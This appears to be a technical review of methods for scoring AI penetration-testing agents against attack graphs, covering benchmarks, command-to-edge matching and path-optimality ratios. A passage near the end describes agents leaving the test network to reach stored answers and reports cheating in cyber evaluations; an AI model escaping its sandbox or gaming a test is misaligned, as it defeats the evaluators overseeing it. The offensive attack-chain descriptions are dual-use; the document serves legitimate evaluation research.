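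Some steps also depend on several conditions at once. One attack that NeuroSploit carried out required a server that did not require signed connections, a certificate service with a misconfigured template, and a domain controller (a server that runs the directory) that an attacker could force to log in to another machine. An ordinary shortest-path query cannot handle these combined conditions, so a program should check all three before it adds one edge representing the whole attack.

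### Three tests and what they scored

*OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, for testing whether language models can help with cyber attacks. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of agent benchmarks, says the framework lets experts build repeatable tests that are more informative than all-or-nothing exercises, and counts three benchmarks in it. One gives models synthetic Active Directory data and compares their answers with BloodHound's. Most of the objections above do not apply to this kind of data, because nobody logs out and there are no files or software flaws beyond what the data describe. But the model only answers questions about a network and never moves through one, so the benchmark does not score attack routes.

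Happe and Cito tested an agent on GOAD, a running network of five Windows servers in three domains, which are separately administered parts of an Active Directory network. GOAD also simulates users who are active in the background. OpenAI's o1 planned the attack, and GPT-4o wrote and ran the commands. The agent started with network access and a list of likely user names, but no working account. Each run lasted two hours. Happe and Cito planned to stop once two runs in a row produced neither a new account nor a new lead (a promising weakness that the agent had noted but not yet exploited), which happened after six runs.

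| Run | Accounts compromised | Leads left over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |

The six runs compromised five different accounts in all. Happe and Cito conclude that the results converge even though individual runs take different sequences of actions. The accounts and leads they counted do converge, but they did not score routes, and two runs can compromise the same account in different ways. The saturation may also partly reflect the time limit, since every run ended with at least five leads the agent could still have followed. Longer runs, or newer models than these two, might have found more.

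Happe and Cito say they did not use the lab's published diagrams as a baseline because the lab's maintainers keep adding weaknesses, so the diagrams do not show every possible route. A graph collected from the installed lab would avoid this problem because it would describe the version under test, but it would still lack the guessed passwords and the credentials in files. Happe and Cito released their logs, so other researchers could map the attacks to a fuller graph and score the routes.

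The NeuroSploit study gave its agents a better start, with a working low-privileged account. A BloodHound graph suits this starting point better because it shows what an attacker can do with an account but little about how to get the first one. Dos Santos, who built NeuroSploit, ran it with nine models. For comparison, three of them were also run without it, using a general instruction and the same attack software. NeuroSploit contains 22 sets of written instructions for particular Active Directory attacks and seven more for multi-stage chains.

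| | With NeuroSploit, nine models | Without it, three Claude Opus models |
|---|---|---|
| Technique categories covered, out of 14 | 96.4–100% | 21.4–53.6% |
| Stages completed in the seven chains | 91.7–100% | 8.6–25.0% |

The upper row measures kinds of technique, although the abstract describes it as coverage of attack paths. An agent could use every technique in the list along one route and score 100% without finding any other route. Dos Santos also reports that the tool with Opus 4.8 found all 31 planted weaknesses, and argues that its exhaustive coverage ensures that it reports all available paths. This doesn't follow, because the study does not enumerate the lab's routes, and a network can contain weaknesses that nobody planted, as the CIDeX exercise showed.

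The chain score is closer to a route score because each chain is an ordered series of steps. But the seven chains are NeuroSploit's own instructions, and the study does not compare them with an independent graph. A model that took control of a domain through a different sequence would get no credit for it on this measure. The comparison therefore favours the tool by design, so it is hard to say how much of the gap reflects better attacking. The sample size is also unclear because the protocol specifies three runs for each condition, while the analysis of failures refers to nine runs for each model without the tool.

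### Agents that query the graph themselves

Attackers can use BloodHound too, and an agent can run it during the test. NeuroSploit runs it in its opening phase and chooses its next attacks partly based on the results. Happe and Cito's agent rarely used BloodHound's collector. It could not operate the graphical interface, so it installed a command-line program and searched the raw data.

*Thinking in Graphs* proposes that agents keep everything they learn about a network in a graph database. To find a route, an agent runs a shortest-path query and follows the result. Dos Santos argues that a database finds long chains more reliably than a language model rereading its notes, and estimates that a query result takes up about 54 tokens, compared with 3,500 for the notes. The paper demonstrates the queries on a 48-node graph that dos Santos wrote in advance. No live agent built the graph or carried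 out the attack.

If an agent of this kind takes the shortest route, its success is largely due to the query. On the example network, an agent that asks for one shortest path may get either the three-hop route that takes 7 commands or the one that takes 9. Two identical models could receive different efficiency scores because the database returned different routes. If the evaluator's reference also comes from BloodHound, it will tend to lack the same edges as the agent's graph. The agent will then appear to have found the best route even if a shorter one runs through a file that neither graph includes.

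The model still has to translate a question into a correct query, and evaluators can measure this step separately. Nguyen and Vu trained an older open-weight model, Mixtral-8×7B, to write Cypher queries for graphs like BloodHound's and tested it on ten types of question across five synthetic networks. Training raised the share of valid queries from 80% to 94%, but the share of correct answers only rose from 34% to 42%. For about half of the questions, the trained model wrote a valid query that gave the wrong answer. Current models may do much better, but an agent that follows a wrong query result could take a poor route even if it carries out every step well.

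The agent also has to put the right facts into the graph. Dos Santos calls this the main open problem and proposes comparing the graph an agent builds with the true graph of a lab, counting the false edges it adds and the real ones it misses. An evaluator who logs the agent's graph, queries and commands can tell whether a poor route came from missing data, a bad query or a failed step. Running the same model with and without the graph tool would show how much the tool contributes to the route score.

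## Matching an agent's commands to the edges of the graph

An agent's log lists commands and outputs, while the edges of a reference graph are changes of state. Before scoring a route, an evaluator has to decide which edge, if any, each command corresponds to. A command that corresponds to no edge is called unmatched.

Commands and edges rarely correspond one to one. *AUTOPENBENCH* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) presents 33 penetration-testing tasks and lists how many commands an efficient solution to each one takes and how many milestones it passes. One attack on a web application's database takes 16 commands and passes eight milestones. Finding a login service on its usual port takes three commands but passes four milestones, so at least one command must reach more than one milestone.

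An agent's tools also affect how its commands match the graph's edges. Singer and colleagues, who made the MHBench test networks, also built Incalmo, a program that sits between the model and the network. The model writes short Python functions that request high-level tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another host, and Incalmo translates these requests into commands. Some functions infected several hosts at once. On the example network, one function could take the agent from O to W and on to F, two edges that take five commands in the reference graph. An evaluator who counted the function as a single command would conclude that the agent had beaten the optimum, when it only had a better tool. For a fair comparison, evaluators need to either count the low-level commands or give every agent the same tools.

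### An example log

Suppose an agent attacks the example network and reaches the database with 18 commands.

| Commands | What the agent did | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ran a scan that gave it new information | none |
| 2–4 | Broke into the web server | O to W |
| 5–7 | Moved on to the backup server | W to B |
| 8–9 | Repeated the scan twice | none |
| 10–12 | Tried three times, from the web server, to attack a patched service on the database | none |
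| 13–14 | Moved from the web server to the file server | W to F |
| 15–18 | Moved from the file server to the database | F to D |

Twelve commands match an edge and six match none. Of the twelve, nine belong to the route O-W-F-D and three led to the dead end at B. The failed attempts to get from W to D match no edge because the builders patched the service they targeted. No such attack can work, so the graph has no edge from W to D.

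This is the correct assignment. An evaluator who has only the log must work it out by checking what changed on the network, applying rules to the commands, or asking a language model. Each method produces a different kind of error on these 18 commands.

### Checking states and outputs

The most direct evidence that an agent has crossed an edge is the state of the network. After each command, the evaluator's software can check which machines the agent controls. Tung and colleagues did this when they looked for a file on the target instead of trusting the agent's report. On the example log, this check would show that the agent gained W at command 4, B at 7, F at 14 and D at 18. The agent never held M or K, so only one edge can explain each gain, and the check identifies all four edges correctly. If the agent had also held K, it could have reached F from either K or W, and the evaluator would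 need to know which machine the attack came from.

State checks are worse at measuring how many commands each edge took, because they only show how many commands passed between one change and the next. In the example, the intervals are 4, 3, 7 and 4 commands. The edge from W to F appears to take 7 commands instead of 2, because its interval also includes the two repeated scans and the three failed attempts. State checks can also miss what an agent learns. Reading a password in a file is progress for an attacker, but it doesn't change the network.

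Outputs are easier to collect than states because they are already in the log. They record what the agent read, but what it read about the network may be false. *ATOBench* (2026) tests how agents verify a vulnerability when the target's responses are deceptive. It ran 450 episodes in 225 matched pairs, changing the response within each pair but keeping the underlying security fact the same. Some agents kept probing after their chain of evidence had broken. A scoring program that reads the same responses can also be misled. If a fake login page answers "access granted", a program that trusts the response would credit the agent with an edge it never crossed.

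MHBench used the outputs of an agent's commands to determine which states the agent had reached. Its hand-drawn reference graphs have between 125 and 246 states in the May 2025 version. For each network, Singer and colleagues also wrote a correct sequence of commands and stored the output of each one. They treated an agent as having reached a state if the output of one of its commands contained keywords from the corresponding stored output. For a vulnerability scan, a keyword could be the identifier of a particular known flaw.

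Keyword matching can miss a valid step if the agent uses a tool that prints different words. Singer and colleagues acknowledge this and reviewed the logs by hand to catch such cases. Keyword matching can also credit a step the agent didn't take, since an agent that looks up known flaws in a public list may print the right identifier without having examined the server.

The models' best results from five trials on each network ranged from 1% to 30% of the states reached without Incalmo, and from 48% to 100% with it, so a typical run would have scored lower.

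The low percentages partly reflect the shape of the graphs. The largest, with 246 states, represents a network modelled on the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. The agent has to find a file of passwords on one of two web servers and then empty 48 databases. Each database accounts for about five states, so an agent that never finds the file misses nearly the whole graph. Four models reached two of the 246 states (0.8%) without Incalmo and more than 99% with it. The difference is real, but much of it may depend on one or two early steps, after which the agent repeats the same short sequence 48 times.

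The two sets of figures were also measured differently. When a model used Incalmo, a component of Incalmo recorded the states the model reached. For models without Incalmo, someone had to go through the logs, which took so much work that the comparison covers only six of the nine models. The difference in method cannot explain a gap as wide as the one between 0.8% and 99%, but it would make a gap of a few percentage points hard to interpret.

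### Matching commands by rule

Keywords show which states an agent reached, but not what it was doing the rest of the time. To find out, Singer and colleagues compared the agent's commands with the reference solution. They tagged a command as irrelevant if its name and the machine it ran on did not appear in any command of the solution. They then checked whether each remaining command had the right parameters and correct syntax.

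This part of the analysis covers only the two networks on which the agents without Incalmo did best, the Equifax model and a chain of 25 hosts in which each host stores the password to another. Between 47% and 90% of these agents' commands were irrelevant. Many were attempts to guess passwords or attack services that had no weakness. Of the relevant commands, between 6% and 41% were wrongly implemented, though a figure caption in the paper gives this range as a share of all commands. If half of an agent's commands were irrelevant, 41% of the relevant ones would be only about 20% of the total.

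In this analysis, "irrelevant" is broader than "unmatched". A reference solution contains only the steps an attack needs, while a reference graph also contains other steps that would work. The result for the example log depends heavily on which of these two references the evaluator uses.

| What the evaluator compares the log with | Commands rejected, out of 18 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The whole reference graph | 6 | 33% |
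| The solution O-W-F-D | 9 | 50% |
| The solution O-M-K-D | 18 | 100% |

The attack in the last row succeeded, but the agent's log contains no edge of the reference solution, so strict matching would reject every command. MHBench largely avoids this problem because most of its networks had only one successful route. Singer and colleagues also checked by hand that the commands they rejected did not belong to a solution they had overlooked. On a network with many routes, strict matching would be more likely to reject valid commands, and checking the rejected commands by hand would take much longer.

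Rules also have trouble with identical commands that serve different purposes. The three scans in the example log have the same name and ran on the same machine. The MHBench rule accepts all three if the reference solution includes a scan from that machine, and rejects all three otherwise. Either way, it does not distinguish the scan that gave the agent new information from the two repeats. A rule that tracks earlier commands could, but it would still need a way to identify a second scan with slightly different settings, or to determine whether a scan was worth repeating because the network might have changed.

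Rules are useful because anyone can reapply them and get the same result. They typically err by rejecting a valid method that nobody wrote down, which penalises agents for using unusual methods.

The November 2025 revision of *Incalmo* expands MHBench from ten networks to 40. A program generated the 30 new networks by laying out the machines, placing weaknesses along attack paths and checking that each goal is reachable. The evaluator therefore has at least one valid route to each goal without having to draw it by hand, though other routes may also exist.

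The revision also changes the main measures to whether an agent obtained at least one important file or machine, how many it obtained, and how reliably it succeeded. With Incalmo, agents succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks, compared with three for the best earlier system. The reference graphs now serve mainly to explain failures, and the revision gives the same three ranges as the May version. The models, among them GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, are much older than those in the tests by AISI and dos Santos. The percentages therefore illustrate the method but are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

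### A language model as judge

A language model can recognise that two different commands do the same thing, whereas a rule must anticipate how an agent will phrase a command. Gioacchini and colleagues therefore word their milestones generally, so that obtaining a password counts whether the agent uses an automated tool or guesses. They give GPT-4o the agent's log and one milestone at a time, and ask it to identify the command, if any, that reached the milestone. A person can then correct its mistakes. The agent's progress rate is the share of milestones it reached.

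Their worked example has nine commands and eight milestones. The one command that matches no milestone lists the contents of a folder, and the next command reads a file from it. By the benchmark's count, eight commands are enough for this task, so the listing was not strictly necessary, but it was sensible for an agent that did not know the file's name.

*Towards Knowledge Graph-Grounded Evaluation of Agentic LLMs on Cybersecurity Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Schlör, Bohn and colleagues, 2026) presents BraceGreen, a framework that combines a judge with a graph. It covers seven deliberately vulnerable machines from a public collection. The team turned published walkthroughs into graphs with 112 steps in total, between 13 and 20 per machine, and tested the commands on running copies of the machines. Each step has a goal, a standard command, the expected output and the result. The graph also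 links to alternatives where they exist, with an average of 2.3 at each branching point.

The graph handles some cases that a plain list of commands would get wrong. On one machine, the agent logs in remotely and then enters a password when asked. The second step is optional because some programs supply the password in the same command as the login. The graph also marks some alternatives as unsuitable for a particular machine. For example, one program that searches for hidden files by trying common names is generally a valid choice, but it would not find the file that matters on this machine.

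Most of the alternatives, however, are other tools for the same step, such as different programs for downloading a file. On the example network, this would be like listing several ways to get from O to W without mentioning M. Schlör and colleagues describe their graphs as mostly linear chains and plan to allow independent steps in any order. On the machine just described, one step places a program on the target and the next prepares the attacker's computer to receive its connection. An agent could reasonably reverse these steps, but the chain includes only one order. BraceGreen therefore handles different wordings of a step well but provides little information about different routes.

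In the reported test, the agent predicted one step at a time rather than carrying out a continuous attack. At each step it predicted the next command, the next goal or the information it needed next. The judge compared the prediction with the accepted answers, and the agent could retry a limited number of times. The system then gave it the correct answer and moved on to the next step.

| What the agent predicted | Average score |
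|---|---|
| Goal of the next step | 0.72 |
| Information the next step should produce | 0.62 |
| Next command | 0.60 |

The agent completed none of the seven machines, as one would expect from the scores. If a score is read as the chance of getting each step right, and steps are independent, an agent scoring 60% would get 16 steps in a row right about once in 3,500 attempts. But the system corrects the agent after every step, so its errors do not accumulate and it can never leave the reference route. The scores therefore measure how well a model predicts the next step of a known solution, and an agent that would have succeeded by a different route cannot show it.

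Schlör and colleagues take the higher score for goals as a sign that the agent understands strategy better than execution. The score could also be higher because general statements are easier to match. A judge will accept "Gain access to the server" at many points in an attack, while a command matches only if it does one particular thing.

These explanations are hard to choose between because nobody has yet compared the judge's decisions with experts' decisions. GPT-5.1 was both the agent and the judge, so the same error about what a command does may lead the agent to make a mistake and the judge to approve it. The researchers set the judge's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, making its decisions almost repeatable, though they can still be wrong.

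A simple calculation shows how much the missing comparison matters. Let p be the true share of correct predictions, r the share of correct predictions that the judge rejects, and a the share of wrong predictions that it accepts. Then

observed score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a.

Suppose the observed score is 0.60. If the judge accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones, the true share of right answers is about 0.53. If those two rates are swapped, it is about 0.73. These error rates are invented but not extreme, and the range they produce is wider than the gap between BraceGreen's highest and lowest scores.

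On the example log, a judge is most likely to err on commands 10 to 12. They are plausible attacks on the database, so a judge that focuses on their purpose might assign them to the edge from F to D, which would raise that edge's count from four commands to seven. A state check would prevent this, because the agent did not control F until command 14. But the state check alone would assign the same three commands to the edge from W to F, a mistake the judge can correct.

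The methods therefore work best together. State checks can establish when the agent crossed each edge, rules can match commands in familiar forms to edges, and a judge can classify the rest. An expert should label a sample of commands without seeing the judge's answers, so that the evaluator can publish the two error rates with the scores.

### What to do with unmatched commands

Security instructors had to interpret command logs before anyone tested AI agents this way. Artioli, Andreolini and colleagues point out that a dashboard of completed goals does not explain why a trainee did badly. They build on the framework that Andreolini, Colacino and colleagues present in *A framework for the evaluation of trainee performance in cyber exercises*, which models a trainee's activity as a directed graph and uses graph operations to score qualities such as speed and precision.

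An evaluator can compare two graphs by counting the edges that appear in only one of them. The agent in the example crossed four edges. Compared with the route O-W-F-D, the count is one, for the detour from W to B. Compared with O-M-K-D, it is seven, because the agent's four edges are missing from the route and the route's three edges are missing from the log. The six unmatched commands have no edges, so they do not affect either count, and the evaluator has to report them separately.

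How the evaluator presents commands that don't match the graph can change the verdict. In *Evaluating Two Approaches to Assessing Student Progress in Cybersecurity Exercises*, Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues (2021) collected 5,560 commands from 46 students in two exercises and turned each student's history into a graph, using two designs. In the first, software maps every command to a reference graph and uses red for any that fit nowhere, as likely errors or unnecessary actions. In the second, it compares commands and outputs with patterns for each milestone and leaves out anything that doesn't match.

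Twenty-two experienced instructors then each received both graphs for one student. Six judged the student's progress to be better in the graph that left out the unmatched commands. Two thought the graphs came from different students, although the instructions said both were from the same one. Judgments of agents could vary in the same way, because a report on the example log could accurately show either 12 purposeful commands or 18 commands with a third of them in red.

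The software that draws the students' graphs also marks a command in yellow if it fits an edge but the student may not have met the prerequisites. This category would be useful for agents too. If an agent tries to move from F to D before it controls F, the step is valid but premature, and it makes sense to record this separately from an attack on a service with no weakness. Failed commands are harder to place, because one failed command can resemble several milestones. Švábenský and colleagues assign it to the earliest similar one. This rule is consistent, but it can make early steps look harder than they were.

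The commands alone omit some relevant evidence. *Student Assessment in Cybersecurity Training Automated by Pattern Mining and Clustering* (2023) describes a student who was trying to crack an archive's password, stopped for four minutes, probably to find help, and then entered a correct command. The pause shows only in the timestamps. An evaluator of agents should likewise keep the timestamps and any searches or documents between commands, because these may explain why an agent suddenly got a difficult step right.

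For the example log, the evaluator could report one informative scan, two repeated scans and three failed attempts. The evidence doesn't support calling all six wasted, since the first scan may have made the rest of the attack possible.

### Working routes that the graph does not contain

Some commands match no edge because the graph is wrong. Suppose, for this case only, that the builders of the example network accidentally left the database password on the mail server. An agent breaks into M with two commands, finds the password, and uses it to enter D with two more. It reaches the goal in four commands, while every route in the graph takes at least seven.

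If the evaluator treats every unmatched command as an error, half of this agent's commands are errors and its route never reaches the database. Švábenský and colleagues warn of the same problem with students, whose correct but unexpected solutions can show up as mistakes. The instructors in their study considered this a key weakness of the graph that displays every deviation in red. The problem is more serious for intrusion agents because the lowest marks go to attacks that the network's builders did not foresee.

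The evaluator can instead extend the graph, as Švábenský and colleagues recommend. Their software generates the graphs automatically, so an instructor can update the definitions and run it again. Before adding an edge to an attack graph, the evaluator should test it by restoring a clean copy of the network, giving the attacker control of only M, and repeating the two commands. *CyberClear* (2026) automates a similar procedure for reconstructing attacks from logs. One agent proposes a graph of the attack, a second tries to reproduce the steps in a real environment, and a third uses the results to revise the graph.

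If the step works, the evaluator adds a two-command edge from M to D, recalculates earlier scores against the new optimum of four commands, and looks for related edges. If the same password works from the web server, the graph needs another edge from any position where the attacker holds both the password and W.

Language models are unreliable at suggesting missing edges in advance. When Schlör and colleagues asked one to suggest alternatives for BraceGreen, it often proposed trivial substitutions or made up outputs that the commands would not have produced. They concluded that each suggestion needs to be tested on a running machine.

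Extending the graph also introduces a bias. New edges come from the routes that agents take, so the graph becomes most complete around the usual routes of the agents that evaluators test most. If evaluators examine only successful runs, they will also miss new edges that an agent crossed before failing elsewhere. Reviewing the state changes in failed runs would catch many of these edges.

Neither solution suits an agent that leaves the test network. A misconfigured firewall might give it access to the internet, or to the computer that runs the test and stores the answers. If the agent finds the database's contents there, its route would pass a repeat test. But if the evaluator added that route to the graph, it could become the new optimum, and later agents would look inefficient for staying inside the network. If the evaluator counted the commands as errors, the results would group a serious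 incident with mistyped parameters.

Such a run belongs in a separate category. The evaluator can score the commands up to the point where the agent left, withhold the score for the complete route, and describe how the agent got out. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which suggests that evaluators will need this category regularly.

The boundary is not always obvious. An open port that nobody intended, like those on the CIDeX network, is still part of the network under attack, so a route through it belongs in the graph. A management server that the builders use to reset the machines may be connected to the same network without being a permitted target. If the rules do not mention the server, one evaluator could reasonably treat a route through it as a discovery and another could treat it as an escape. Evaluators should therefore list the permitted machines before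 the run and give the agent that list.

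## Path optimality as a ratio of costs

After matching an agent's commands to the graph, an evaluator can compare what the agent spent with the least it could have spent. The simplest comparison is a ratio:

path optimality = optimal cost / agent's cost

A score of 1 means that no route had a lower cost than the agent's, and a score of 0.5 means that the agent's route had twice the minimum cost. The ratio accounts for the size of the network, unlike a raw total.

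### Success weighted by path length

The ratio comes from research on robots that find their way through buildings. By 2018, research groups were testing such robots in incompatible ways, and a working group met to agree on common methods. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, set out its recommendations, including a summary score called success weighted by path length (SPL):

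SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ), for i = 1 to N

N is the number of test runs, and i identifies a particular run. Sᵢ is 1 if run i succeeded and 0 if it failed. ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path from the start to the goal, going around walls, and pᵢ is the length of the path the robot took. The expression max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ) is the larger of the two lengths, so no run can score more than 1.

The group called SPL "rather stringent" and expected 0.5 to be a good score in a complex, unfamiliar building. It suggested testing people on the same tasks to find out what a good score is, and evaluators could do the same with human penetration testers. The group also required the robot to announce that it had finished, because a robot can pass the goal without recognizing it. If the same rule applied on a test network, and the agent in the example log had reached the database at command 18 without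 noticing and stopped at command 28, its cost would be 28.

SPL is still in use. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) used it in *Mine Odyssey* to score eight current models on 180 navigation tasks in Minecraft copies of real places. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the same ratio for language-model agents in general, measured in actions instead of metres.

### Three ratios for one log

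The agent in the example log used 18 commands to reach the database, while the lowest-cost route, O-M-K-D, takes 7. The agent's ratio depends on which of its 18 commands count toward its cost.

| What counts as the agent's cost | Commands | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The route it finally used, O-W-F-D | 9 | 7/9 = 0.78 |
| All the edges it crossed | 12 | 7/12 = 0.58 |
| All commands in the log | 18 | 7/18 = 0.39 |

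The first ratio measures the choice of route. The second also counts the agent's detour to the backup server, and is the closest to SPL, since a robot's path length includes its detours but not the time it spends standing still. The third measures the whole effort, including the scans and the failed attacks on the patched service. *DetourBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents search linked records for evidence and then act on it, takes the third approach, counting every access an agent attempts, even an invalid or repeated one.

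The third ratio is a product of three factors:

7/18 = 7/9 × 9/12 × 12/18 = 0.78 × 0.75 × 0.67

The three factors correspond to the choice of route, the dead end and the unmatched commands. The last is the lowest, so commands that crossed no edge lowered this agent's score the most. An agent that took the best route but ran 11 unmatched commands would also score 0.39, for different reasons, so it makes sense to publish all three ratios.

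The ratios also differ in how much they depend on the matching. If a judge wrongly assigned the three failed attacks to the edge from F to D, the first ratio would fall to 7/12 and the second to 7/15, or 0.47. The third would stay the same because it depends only on the number of commands.

In this log, the number of commands the agent used on each edge matches that edge's weight in the graph. Suppose it had needed six commands to break into the web server instead of three. Its route would still score 7/9 using the graph's weights, but 7/12 using the commands it actually ran. The first score measures only the choice of route, while the second also reflects how well the agent carried out each step. Either is defensible, but evaluators should say which one they used.

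### Hops, commands, time and risk

O-W-F-D scores 3/3 when measured in hops, because no route has fewer than three edges, but 0.78 when measured in commands. The choice of measure can also change which route is best. Suppose each command takes a minute, and the step from K to D also involves a three-minute wait for an administrator to log in. O-M-K-D and O-M-K-F-D then take 10 minutes each, while the agent's route, O-W-F-D, takes 9 and becomes the best. Its first ratio rises from 0.78 to 1 and its third from 0.39 to 9/18 = 0.50, although the agent ran the same commands.

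Navigation researchers ran into the same problem. Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, pointed out that a robot's shortest path is often not its fastest. A robot that stops to turn on the spot can keep close to corners, while one that steers as it moves takes a wider curve but may arrive sooner. SPL favours the first robot and also ignores pauses. They therefore proposed a score based on time:

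SCT = S × T / max(C, T)

S is again 1 for success and 0 for failure, C is the time the robot took, and T is the shortest time in which it could have reached the goal, given how it moves. In 12 runs in a real apartment, the steering robot averaged 48 seconds and the turning robot 74, although the steering robot's path was slightly longer (7.0 metres against 6.8). The turning robot scored higher on SPL (91 against 89, out of 100), but the steering robot scored higher on the time-based score (57 against 37).

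Time would also capture waiting on a test network, but it depends on how fast the provider runs the model. Token counts don't depend on that speed, and they include the model's reasoning, which a count of commands leaves out. However, the numerator is hard to set in tokens, because an attack graph can give the minimum number of commands but not the minimum number of tokens. Money adds the effects of pricing. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that token use and dollar cost led to different conclusions about which agents were efficient, mainly because of providers' prices and differences in caching, the reuse of text the model has already processed. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a cost-aware evaluation of security agents, treats every tool call as free, which suits a customer paying for a model better than a defender watching for scans.

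An evaluator can also assign a higher cost to some commands than to others. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026) uses a reward that deducts 1 point for a step and 10 for a failed action. If each of the three failed attacks in the example log had a cost of 10 and every other command had a cost of 1, the total would be 45 and the third ratio would drop to 7/45, or 0.16.

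Failed attacks may warrant a higher penalty because they can set off alarms, but the right amount depends on how much the attacker minds being caught. *Exposing Surveillance Detection Routes via Reinforcement Learning, Attack Graphs, and Cyber Terrain* (2022) trained an attacking program by trial and error under different penalties for risk. With the lowest penalty, the program took over medium-risk machines along its route. With a penalty 11 times as high, it kept to low-risk machines except for one high-risk machine it could not avoid. Either route could appear suboptimal if scored with the penalty used to produce the other.

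Another problem is that probabilities can produce two different ratios. *Composite Metrics for Network Security Analysis* (2020) gives an example with two routes through three machines each, which succeed with probabilities of 14.3% and 10.9%. If an agent took the second route, dividing its probability by the first route's gives 0.76. Converting the probabilities to additive costs with −log p, as a shortest-path algorithm requires, and dividing the first route's cost by the second's gives 0.88. Both methods rank the routes in the same order, but an evaluator who averages scores over several networks has to use the same one throughout.

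If steps can fail, the best plan may not be a fixed route. *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)* (2017) shows that the most probable single path and the best policy can begin with different attacks. Suppose one attack on a machine works 60% of the time and otherwise crashes it permanently. Another works 50% of the time, crashes the machine permanently 10% of the time, and otherwise changes nothing. The first is better for a single attempt, but an attacker who can keep repeating the second will eventually succeed with a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. Scoring against a reference that allows only one attempt per step would penalize an agent for choosing the second attack, even when it can be repeated and is the better choice.

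### Failed runs

SPL scores a failed run as zero, so it mixes ability with efficiency. In Anderson and colleagues' examples, a robot that takes the shortest path in half of its runs and fails in the rest scores 0.5, and so does a robot that always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary. A network's owner would be much more worried by an intrusion agent like the second robot.

SPL equals the success rate multiplied by the average ratio over the successful runs, so the two components are easy to separate. In Cao and colleagues' results, GPT-6 Astra has a higher SPL than Claude Opus 5.5.

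| | Success rate | SPL | SPL divided by success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.6% | 53.7% | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.9% | 50.4% | 0.68 |

When Opus 5.5 succeeded, its paths were closer to the reference length than Astra's were. This may not mean that it navigates more efficiently, since the tasks that only Astra solved may be ones where any agent would take detours. Cao and colleagues caution that their averages do not compare the models on only the tasks both solved.

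The same caution applies to scores that leave out failed runs. *Learning Your Way Without Map or Compass* (2019) reports such a score for robots, and *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reports one for agents that use websites. Both invert the ratio, so higher numbers are worse. In the website study, OpenAI's Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as the human reference on the tasks it completed, while other agents took about as many. The study attributes Operator's extra steps to its extensive exploration, which helped it complete more tasks, whereas the others committed to one approach and tended to get stuck.

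Averaging the ratio over successes alone can rank the weaker agent higher. Suppose agent A solves an easy network at the minimum cost and fails on a hard one. Agent B solves both, the easy one at the minimum cost and the hard one with a ratio of 0.6. A then averages 1 and B averages 0.8, although B did at least as well on both networks.

The remedy is to compare agents only on the cases that all of them solved, where A and B would tie at 1. Yokoyama and colleagues did this with the 87% of test runs in which all six versions of their simulated robots succeeded. Over all runs, the best steering robot and a turning robot had almost the same SPL, 88.1 and 88.4. On the shared successes, the turning robot scored 95.1 and the steering robot 91.6, so the turning robot's paths were closer to the shortest. Its higher failure rate had hidden this difference in the overall scores. *Big Enough to Break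 Out* (2026), a test of penetration-testing agents, similarly compares efficiency only when two conditions have the same outcome.

Comparing ratios on tasks that every model solves can reveal differences that do not show in success rates. Every model tested in *DetourBench* solved the same eight of its 25 tasks in all three attempts. On those eight tasks, the models' average ratios still differed by 0.07 to 0.19, three to nine times the difference between repeated runs of the same model.

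But the set can't include more tasks than the weakest agent solved. The lowest-scoring model in *Mine Odyssey* solved 28 of the 180 tasks, so a comparison of all the models could use at most those 28, which are probably among the easiest. Adding another weak model could shrink the set further and change everyone's score. Comparing two agents at a time keeps more tasks, but each pair then has a different set.

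Limits on effort also affect which runs count as failures. DetourBench stops a run at one and a half times the minimum cost, rounded up, so a successful run can't score much below two thirds. This partly explains why the models' average ratios all lie between 0.80 and 0.89 while their success rates range from 58.7% to 96.0%. Of 99 failed runs, 95 had reached the limit, and 47 of those were within two accesses of the goal. With a higher limit, some would presumably have succeeded with low ratios.

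For failed runs, DetourBench calculates the least cost still needed to finish. On the example network, its rule would stop an agent after 11 commands. The agent in the example log would then hold the web server and the backup server, and would need at least 6 more commands to finish, going through F. Measured against the minimum of 7, its progress would be 1 − 6/7, or 0.14. An agent that ran out of commands while holding M and K would need only 2 more, so its progress would be 0.71. SPL would give both agents zero. *Answering Without Arriving* (2026), a navigation study, likewise reports both SPL and how much closer an agent got to its target.

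This measure doesn't work after an irreversible mistake, and DetourBench counts those runs separately. On a network, the equivalent mistake might be an attack that crashes the only machine leading to the goal.

### Ratios above one

If the reference graph lacks the lowest-cost route, the optimum is too high and an agent can beat it. For example, if the edge from K to D were missing, an agent that took O-M-K-D would score 9/7, or 1.29. A score above 1 is therefore a reason to look for a missing edge. SPL's formula would reduce the score to 1, which hides the error and gives the agent the same score as one that used 9 commands.

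Even without the cap, most agents' scores would not reveal the error. The example log would score 9/18 = 0.50 instead of 0.39, which still looks plausible. The error barely affects rankings on a single network, because the wrong numerator raises every uncapped score by the same proportion. However, it distorts averages over several networks if some references are more complete than others.

Incomplete references are likely to be common. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) generated attack graphs for a set of security challenges and found that only 51.9% contained every vulnerability the challenges' authors had listed. A missing vulnerability may or may not lie on the lowest-cost route. In *Mine Odyssey*, the program that computes the reference paths cannot produce paths that involve swimming or jumping across gaps, so an agent that does either may find a shorter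 path. Cao and colleagues disclose this limitation, but they cap each task's score at 1, so their averages do not show whether any agent found one.

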